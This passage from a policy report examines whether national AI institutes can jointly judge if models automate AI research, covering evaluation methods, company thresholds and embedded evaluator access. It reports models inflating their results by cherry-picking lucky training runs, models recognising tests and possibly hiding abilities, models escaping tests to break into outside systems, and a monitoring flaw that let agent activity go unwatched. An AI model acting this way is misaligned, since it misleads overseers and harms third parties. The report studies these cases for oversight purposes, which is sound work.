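Both institutes ranked the models in the same order by rate of full success, but Singapore's rate for Model A was nearly five times Korea's. Treating every run as independent gives an agreement score of about 3. This score somewhat overstates the disagreement, because ten runs of one scenario provide less information than ten separate scenarios would.

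The institutes attributed the gap to differences in the set-up and in the software around the models. They had agreed on the tasks and main settings but deliberately allowed some technical differences, including in the prompts. The scoring also widened the gap, because a run counted as a success only if it met every condition. In Singapore's tests, Model A met 85% of the conditions for doing the job correctly, compared with 73% in Korea's. If a task had five independent conditions, a run would meet all of them 44% of the time at Singapore's rate (0.85⁵) and 21% at Korea's (0.73⁵).

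The safety percentages are closer, but they can be misleading. In Korea's runs, 82% of the safety conditions for Model C never applied because the agent did not get far enough to leak anything, so the model's score of 59.6% is based on only 47 checks.

The matching rankings would help a company choose between the three models, but not a government that had set a threshold. If the threshold were full success in 20% of runs, Model A would have crossed it in Singapore and fallen well short in Korea.

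### What has the Network agreed?

In February 2026, the Network published a list of points its members agreed on. Several of these points address problems from the exercises. According to UK AISI, the members agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, read through the records for faults, and include estimates of uncertainty. The members did not say how much uncertainty would be acceptable or how far apart two results must be to count as disagreeing. They also left open how to test a complete AI product, as opposed to the model inside it.

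NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) called the consensus preliminary. It added that the American centre takes part to advance practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would continue to advocate for American interests. Other members presumably have interests of their own, but China, which is not a member, could easily use NIST's open statement of American interests to dismiss a finding by the Network as political.

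Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a longer guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, when they met in Seoul in July 2026. It is mainly for outside evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can grade. As a starting point, it recommends setting aside 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score and using the rest to refine the prompts. Otherwise a tester could keep refining the prompts until the model did well on certain questions, then report an inflated score on those same questions.

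The guide also tells evaluators to:

- run each question several times
- check AI graders against human ones
- record the exact model version, the company hosting it and all the settings
- look for signs that the model cheated, for example by finding the answers online
- investigate large differences from other published results.

The institutes would probably have caught some of the pilot's problems sooner if they had followed this advice. But two institutes could follow it and still get different scores, because it allows different prompts when the aim is to find the best a model can do. It also allows several ways of stating uncertainty, so a ± figure could still mean different things in different reports.

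The guide's exclusions matter more for a threshold on automating AI research. It does not cover agent tests in depth, though much of its advice applies to them, and it does not cover how to interpret results at all. A model that automated AI research would have to work as an agent for hours or days, and deciding whether its score amounted to automation would require interpreting it. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

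### Why is there no joint finding?

The simplest reason is that the Network's members did not try to produce one. They picked models that were already public, and in later reports they hid which model got which score. This probably made it easier to discuss faults openly, since nobody had to accuse a company of anything. But a government cannot act on a finding without knowing which model it is about.

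Beginning with methods made sense. In the pilot, the institutes traced a gap of several points to its causes within weeks, whereas the German measurement institute's oxygen error affected two rounds of kilogram comparisons. The AI institutes could find the causes quickly because they shared their code and the model's full answers. Sharing is harder when the code contains secret test questions or the answers describe how to attack a computer network.

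Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise by the Network after the agent tests of July 2025. Of the tests described here, only the British and American ones in 2024 covered AI development, and the two institutes used different tasks. No two institutes have published results from running the same AI research tasks on the same model.

No government was waiting on the results to make a decision, either. In a paper for the Seoul meeting, the French institute advised evaluators with limited resources to first ask who will use a result and what result would change their next step. Nobody has had to answer those questions for the joint exercises so far.

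## Can AI capability be measured well enough to support a shared finding?

Two institutes would have to agree on what to measure before they could jointly decide whether a model can automate AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set thresholds for that capability, but they describe quite different things.

### What the companies mean by automating AI research

The thresholds appear in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The table paraphrases the 2025 versions and adds wording Anthropic introduced in February 2026.

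| Company | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | An AI agent does research better than human scientists, or a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
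| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |
| Anthropic, 2025 | AI can do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely |
| Anthropic, 2026 | AI can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams |

Some of these thresholds are about replacing people, some about helping them, and some about the overall speed of progress. A model could easily meet one and miss another. If every researcher at a company has an excellent AI assistant but spends most of the week waiting for computer chips to become free, the model might meet OpenAI's High threshold while the company's progress stays as slow as before.

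Most of the thresholds also refer to the company's own staff or past. The same model might speed up one company a lot and another hardly at all, depending on how many chips each has and how its teams work, whereas a kilogram has the same mass in Ottawa and Berlin. An outside institute could not reproduce a company's result in its own laboratory.

The companies have also used different kinds of evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI decided that its new model GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold but a sister model, Sol, did not. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the decision and praises OpenAI for admitting it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the models, includes a section of tests for this threshold.

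Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had announced that the company now had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on how its own researchers use AI agents. The researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, though the company warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with those measures.

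When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it relied on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether the model had reached the 2025 threshold. According to the system card, Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule this out. None of the employees thought that three months of better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

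People who use a model every day know things about it that a test will miss, but they can misjudge how much it helps them. In early 2025, the research group METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers and 246 real tasks, randomly deciding whether they could use AI on each task. Afterwards, the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). AI tools are far better now, so the slowdown is out of date, but the error in the programmers' estimates is still a good reason not to base an international finding on a staff survey.

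### Is AI speeding up Google DeepMind?

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reached a more cautious conclusion than OpenAI did. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, but also that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

By then AI was writing more than 75% of the lab's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement had risen from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

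It may seem odd that AI can write most of the code without speeding up the research. Suppose that coding takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, while everything else takes as long as before:

overall speed-up = 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10) ≈ 1.6

Even if coding took no time, the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6). If the researchers then spent the saved time waiting for experiments to finish, the project would go no faster.

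On 29 November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases. He was using the term loosely, which is why his claim sounds like the opposite of the October report. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the term covered AI systems that help researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs, and that he did not claim the process runs on its own.

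The two statements can both be true. The report was about whether progress had sped up, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining where the progress came from. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab might need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. The interview also came later, after Google had released three more Gemini 4 models, and a lab can release models more often without improving them any faster.

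The two accounts are still in some tension. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the report attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. Kavukcuoglu gave self-improvement much more of the credit. The setting may have mattered, since a finding of large acceleration in a safety report could have triggered the company's own threshold, while a chief executive talking to a newspaper has reason to make the technology sound impressive. Settling the question would require knowing how fast Google would have progressed without AI, and nobody has run that experiment.

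### Can AI rediscover a human invention?

An institute could give a model a piece of AI research and see how well it does, instead of measuring a whole company. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test of this kind from the research group Epoch AI.

Epoch's researchers picked a recent paper on a training technique in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing method. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and write up the results. The researchers compared each model's improvement with that of the human-designed technique in the paper.

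On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human improvement. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after the researchers accounted for this and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task. Most of the remaining improvement seemed to come from existing methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

Both models overstated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the ones that happened to score well. Fable 5 described this in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of about one point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than average. Epoch's staff found the problem only by checking the work in detail.

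InnovationEval is closer to the question governments care about than a set of programming puzzles is, and it has a clear human standard. But it covers only one paper in one area of AI, and a model that fails to match that paper might do better on another. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research, but added that progress had been exceptionally fast.

This doesn't contradict OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch published in October, before that model came out, and a good assistant can be very useful to a researcher without being able to invent a new technique alone.

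### One model, two scores

Institutes that agree on the task can still get different results, as South Korea's and Singapore's did, because a model's score depends on the software around it. A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles without instructions, so players have to work out the rules by trying things.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave GPT-6.2 Astra 100% in November with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. With the standard setup, it scored 70.3%. Mowshowitz quotes both results in another post, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, ahead of Astra, even though Astra can solve the whole test with the adapted one.

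The standard setup is the same for every model, which makes it better for comparing them. The adapted setup shows more of what Astra can do, so it is more useful to a government worried about dangerous abilities. But it may include help that ordinary users don't have.

One way to avoid confusion is to define exactly what a score applies to. *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, from the AI measurement research group Stanford AIMS, defines the system under test as a specific combination of model, version of the surrounding software, and reasoning effort. By this definition, the same model with different software is a different system, so ARC Prize measured two systems and got one score for each.

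Two institutes could use this to make sure they were testing the same thing, but a threshold for automating AI research is about what somebody could do with a model, including with software that nobody has written yet.

### Why it is harder to show that a model can't do something

Testers can show that a model is able to do a difficult research project if it completes the project and they rule out cheating, but if it fails, they have shown only that it failed with the instructions, tools and budget they gave it.

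Repeating the test helps with one part of this problem, which is chance. Suppose a model fails all of n independent attempts at a task. The highest success rate p that is still reasonably consistent with this, using the usual 5% cut-off, comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 10 failures, p is about 26%, and for 100 failures it is about 3%. Even a model with a 3% success rate would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 100 attempts. A company with plenty of computing power could run the task that many times and keep a successful result, provided it could recognise one.

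The calculation also applies only to the setup in the test. A nuclear inspector can estimate the smallest loss of plutonium that the instruments would reliably detect, because measurement errors are fairly predictable. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much a better set of tools would raise a model's score. The scores from ARC Prize's two setups differed by almost 30 points, and nobody could have predicted that gap from the lower score alone.

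Testers can also be wrong when they report a success. The model may have memorised the answer, found a flaw in the scoring, or inflated its results as Sol and Fable 5 did. Testers can look for these faults in the records of a successful attempt, but the records of a failed attempt don't show which better tools they missed.

This matters because governments will often want a finding that a model has *not* crossed the threshold, which would let a company release it. That is the hardest finding to support with a test.

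### When benchmark scores and real work disagree

A test can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. Two examiners marking a written driving test would agree almost perfectly, but their marks would not show whether someone can park. Specialists call this a problem of validity.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own projects and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard Epoch expects from employees, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. But the two models are roughly tied on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

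None of the six models met the full standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use AI models as graders.

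These results come from one organisation's tasks and one set of graders, who may have particular tastes. Another employer might have found a smaller gap, or the opposite one. Still, the results show that two institutes would gain little by agreeing on benchmark scores alone. Both might report that the models were equally capable and miss a difference that an employer would notice within a week.

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI website, notes that Bengio and colleagues found that current techniques often fail to predict how AI will perform in the real world. Test conditions may differ from ordinary use, or the scores may be too high. The article recommends testing AI systems throughout their lifecycle and balancing standard tests with ones adapted to local needs. This is sensible, but results from the adapted tests would be harder to compare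 between countries.

### Tests that stop working

Many tests also become less useful over time. The simplest reason is saturation, when the best models get nearly everything right. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people could solve all its puzzles, but the leading models scored below 1%. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics test.

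Saturation especially weakens findings that a model lacks a capability. As long as models fail an easy research task, institutes can reasonably conclude that the models would also fail to automate the whole job. Once models pass the task, institutes can no longer draw that conclusion, but passing doesn't show that the models can do the whole job either. Anthropic was in this position with Claude Opus 4.6 when it turned to a staff survey.

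Contamination is another reason. If a model's training text includes the answers, a high score may partly reflect memory. InnovationEval had this problem before Epoch published it. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while the researchers were finishing their write-up, and both had probably been trained on the original paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding that paper's method without citing it. It still didn't match the original result, so the models were weak at carrying out ideas as well as having them.

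Some models can also tell when they are being tested and may behave differently. Unlike a metal weight on a scale, a model could hide an ability if it had learned that showing it would lead to restrictions. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, and Mowshowitz expects later versions to always recognise them unless OpenAI changes its approach.

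A model can recognise a test without deliberately failing it, and Google DeepMind's October report examines deliberate underperformance separately. But if a model did hide an ability, a second institute using similar tests would probably get the same low score, so comparing the results would not reveal the mistake.

### Four releases in eleven weeks

Even a good test takes time to run, check and publish, and by then the developer may have released a newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September. OpenAI then released updated versions of two other models on 7 October (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026), GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026) and GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Google released its four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

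The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Not every release is a big advance, but at that average rate, if an institute takes four months to publish a result, the newest models will be about 1.4 times as capable on the same measure (2^(4/8)) when it appears.

Even if the company keeps the tested version unchanged, what people can do with it will change as they write better software or spend more on computing. OpenAI, for instance, released GPT-6 Astra with an update to the software that lets it operate a computer, and reported that the two together completed tasks 1.9 times as fast as before.

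A finding could allow for this with a margin. Anthropic's survey did so roughly, by asking what the model might do after three months of improvements to its tools. The institutes could also say how long they expect a finding to hold and what kind of change would require a new test.

### How much could better methods help?

AI institutes need not give up because of these problems. Scientists in other fields also measure things that change, and four of their safeguards against misleading results look useful here.

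**Shared reference tasks** would make results easier to compare, but they have to stay secret or change often. InnovationEval's design is promising because the institutes could repeat it with a new paper each time, published after the model's training data ends. They would need many papers, though, and each test costs thousands of dollars in computing and takes experts days to check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure infrastructure for evaluations among its research priorities, so the tools for sharing secret tests are still at an early stage.

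**Human baselines** help readers interpret a score. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR compared AI agents with 61 human experts on seven AI research tasks. With two hours for each task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, the experts scored about twice as high. Newer models would do much better, but the experiment shows that calling an AI "as good as a human expert" is incomplete unless the testers also say how much time each had.

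**Preregistration**, or fixing the method in advance as drug companies do, would stop testers from picking the best of ten runs afterwards and make it easier to notice when a model does so. It fits less well with elicitation, because testers often discover the best approach only by experimenting. One way round this is to keep some questions back for the final score, as the Network advises.

Reporting a range would show how much a result depends on the setup. For GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, an institute could report 70% to 100% instead of choosing one figure. Whether this is precise enough depends on the threshold governments set. They could agree that the model exceeds 50%, because both setups put it above that, but not whether it exceeds 85%. For most tests, the top of the range is also likely to be too low, because someone may find a better setup later.

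A more ambitious idea is to predict scores. In the Stanford competition, teams write programs that estimate the chance that a given AI system will answer a given question correctly, including questions the programs have never seen. The organisers check the estimates against unreleased records of the systems' answers, using the Brier score. This is the average of (estimate − result)², where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a program that always estimates 50% scores 0.25. If such predictions became reliable, institutes might be able to compare results from different tests, or notice that a score was suspiciously low. The competition closed on 30 November 2026, and the organisers are still analysing the entries.

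Better methods will help most with positive findings about specific tasks. Two institutes could already agree, with some care, that a particular model in a particular setup achieved at least 15% of a human team's improvement. They would find it much harder to agree that no setup could achieve more.

Governments would still need to choose what to measure. If they want to know how much AI speeds up research, they could ask companies to repeat METR's experiment with their own staff, randomly allowing AI on some tasks and forbidding it on others. This would be better evidence than a survey, though companies may not want to give up their best tools for half of their work, and faster tasks do not always lead to faster progress.

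## Who may examine the most capable AI models, and on whose terms?

AI companies hold most of the evidence on whether AI can automate AI research, including unreleased models, records of their computing and the experience of their staff. IAEA inspectors have a treaty right to visit declared nuclear plants, but outsiders usually need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased AI model.

### Testing a model just before release

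Since GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, that it had worked with the American and British institutes and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates.

According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from the British research organisation GovAI, most outside testers have used an API. This online connection lets them send a model questions and read its answers, so they see what the model does but very little of how the company trains, uses or monitors it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American think tank IAPS, argues that even leading evaluators, including the US government's centre, lack the time and access they need for rigorous testing.

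Outsiders can evaluate a model without its developer's help only if the model is already public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, and the developers cooperated on 12. The other three cover Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, that anyone can download.

Testing just before release is late for checking whether a model can automate AI research, because a company can use the model in its own research long before selling it. By then, the model may already have helped to build its successor. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use. Apollo, which tests models for deception, also worries about models that recognise tests, and has called for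 evaluators to have "white-box" access, meaning a view of the model's internal workings (Apollo Research, 2026).

### What METR found at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is probably the closest an outside group has come to a finding on AI research automation.

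*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR studied performance data on Anthropic's released and unreleased models, records of computing and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help.

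The estimate is very uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. A government that had set its threshold at a doubling of the pace could not tell from this estimate whether Anthropic had reached it. But an institute that tested only the finished model could not have made an estimate, because it would not have seen the computing and staffing records.

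METR also reviewed what Anthropic had published about the same risk. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with the size and framing of a staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Few outsiders could have made that judgement, because METR had read a private version of the company's report and much other unpublished data.

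Even so, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. It could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

### What is law and what is a promise?

No law required Anthropic to let METR do this. The existing rules are narrower, as this table shows. The details of the EU code and the two state laws come from Charnock and colleagues.

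| Source | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it, including its source code |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign | Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Law | Large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law's requirements |
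| California, SB 53 | Law | Developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally |
| Company statements, September 2026 | Promise | Outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's |

The Commission's power is the strongest of these, but the AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so its reach over a model that an American company uses only for its own research is doubtful. California's rule addresses internal use, but the company writes the assessment and the state receives a summary. The Illinois auditor checks whether a company complies with the law, and can do so without testing the company's strongest model.

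### From pilots to promises

The September statements were about embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside a company, usually in its offices. METR had tried this on a small scale in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The tester found that changing a single setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR thought the flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

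A second visit showed how much narrow access can limit an investigation. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

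In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also said they supported the idea.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for:

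- evaluators that the company does not own or govern, that have no other significant business with it, and that keep full editorial control
- several evaluation groups with different expertise, who can say publicly where they disagree
- openness about methods, findings and access, with a time-limited redaction process that protects only specific interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety
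- protection from lawsuits and loss of funding when a finding is unflattering
- the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

The letter does not forbid payment, only payment or other rewards that depend on the findings.

OpenAI published its own list four days later. Its seven principles include time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that someone could exploit, but it makes less sense for a finding that a model has crossed a threshold, since there may be nothing to fix and other governments would want to know at once.

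*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, discusses how to make sure that the promised access produces useful results. An evaluator with a desk and a company laptop still needs a precise question, a way to answer it and permission to publish. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests starting from specific safety claims that the developer has made and trying to prove or disprove them. For research automation, the claim might be that AI has not yet doubled the company's rate of progress.

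### What OpenAI's assessors may do

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Subject | Time on site or main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with a test of its monitoring planned | Not stated |
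| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour are | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are serious subjects, and the assessors will see things outsiders rarely see, such as versions of a model partway through training. But none of the four is studying how far AI has automated OpenAI's research.

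Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in most detail. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. It describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, though OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information. It may not publish any results about internal-only models. In a study of research automation, that condition would prevent publication of the most important results.

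Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but an employee's warning may reach the public only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

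Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said staff interviews matter because they help evaluators find their blind spots.

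OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI have already agreed to aim for a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz was glad that the programme existed, since nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but thought it clearly fell short of Altman's promise. By 4 December, Nightingale researchers were warning that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

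Charnock and colleagues had recommended continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Amodei has promised an ongoing arrangement at Anthropic, but the assessments at OpenAI whose lengths are public last six weeks and four months.

### Can evaluators afford to annoy a company?

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it does accept access and free tokens, which are units of model use. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI either, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. These arrangements pose less of a conflict of interest than the one at Boeing, which paid the engineers who checked the 737 MAX on the government's behalf. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before Goodfire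 turned it down.

An unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank about this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used AI. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. But until a company approved its non-public information for publication, it could withdraw without METR disclosing the withdrawal. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company took part and then left.

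METR wrote that its need for good relationships had affected the design of the exercise and some smaller decisions. It challenged relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and most of these choices are defensible individually. But a foreign government that already suspects American evaluators of being too close to American companies could quote much of this account as evidence.

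The Forum's proposal for protected funding would help with money, but it would not stop a company from choosing a friendlier evaluator next time. Financial auditors have the same problem, but the law usually requires companies to have an audit, so they cannot respond to a critical auditor by skipping the audit.

### Why companies limit access

The companies mainly want to protect their secrets. An evaluator working in their offices may overhear conversations or see work unrelated to the assessment, and could later join a competitor. For research automation, there is also a safety argument. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that could "accelerate other AI developers". If METR had published exactly how Anthropic used AI to speed up its research, other companies might have copied it.

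This is a good reason for some redactions, and the Forum's conditions would probably allow many of them. But Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, so the public has to trust that it used that right only for this purpose. Charnock and colleagues would give companies a narrower right, which would not let them remove findings merely because they were unfavourable.

They also suggest that companies can prevent leaks by giving evaluators company laptops, logging what they open and barring them from joining a competitor for a time. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. With rules like these, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be able to go straight to a rival. Working on site can also be safer than remote testing, which may require the company to send passwords over the internet.

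Companies also worry about their reputation and the courts. An evaluator's notes could become evidence in a lawsuit, as happened when an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues accept that companies will have to bear some of this risk, since an assessment that could never embarrass anyone would provide little assurance. They also acknowledge that voluntary assessments may expose careful companies to legal trouble that companies refusing assessment avoid, which is an argument for making assessments compulsory.

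Tests can harm other people too. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and by 9 September 2026 it had disclosed a fourth. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models' instructions described a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. If an outside evaluator had run such a test, the victim might have sued the evaluator, the developer or both. An access agreement can settle who must isolate the test and who pays for any damage, but it cannot stop the victim from suing. The Forum's proposed protection against retaliation would not help, because it concerns lawsuits by the company under evaluation.

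### Can a second country check a finding it cannot see?

Evaluators also have reasons to keep some information secret. A test of whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon may contain instructions for making one. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post for the Network by Canada's ISED, argues that evaluators should publish as much as they can but withhold material such as dangerous questions and answers, and methods for getting round a model's safeguards. It says they should also withhold many ordinary test questions, because developers might otherwise train new models on them.

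The amount of detail would depend on the audience. The public would get a description of the test, including how the evaluators wrote and checked the questions, and perhaps some harmless examples. Trusted bodies, such as other members of the Network, could see more under suitable controls. The developer might get the full details of any weakness in order to fix it.

This is a sensible compromise, but a description lets readers judge only whether the test was well designed, not whether the score is right. The British institute could perhaps ask its Canadian colleagues for the questions and rerun them, provided the developer gave it the same version of the model. China is outside the Network and would probably have only the public description.

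A second institute could also write its own secret questions. If both tests gave similar results, neither institute would have to show the other its questions. If the results differed, as the American and British results on hacking did in 2024, the institutes would probably need to see each other's questions to find out why.

METR's finding about Anthropic is harder to check because it rests mostly on company records and interviews. A second country would need to see the same records, but this could be done without copies leaving the building. In American patent cases, the other side's experts can read a company's source code on that company's own computers, and European Central Bank inspectors work in locked rooms with read-only access to a bank's systems. An AI company could let a few foreign experts read the redacted evidence this way and then state publicly whether it supports the conclusion.

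Anthropic might let British experts examine its most capable models but refuse Chinese experts, and the American government might object to either. For now, the fullest version of an assessment may not reach any government. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and its published terms do not mention sending them to a national institute.

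## Would governments and companies be bound by a joint AI finding?

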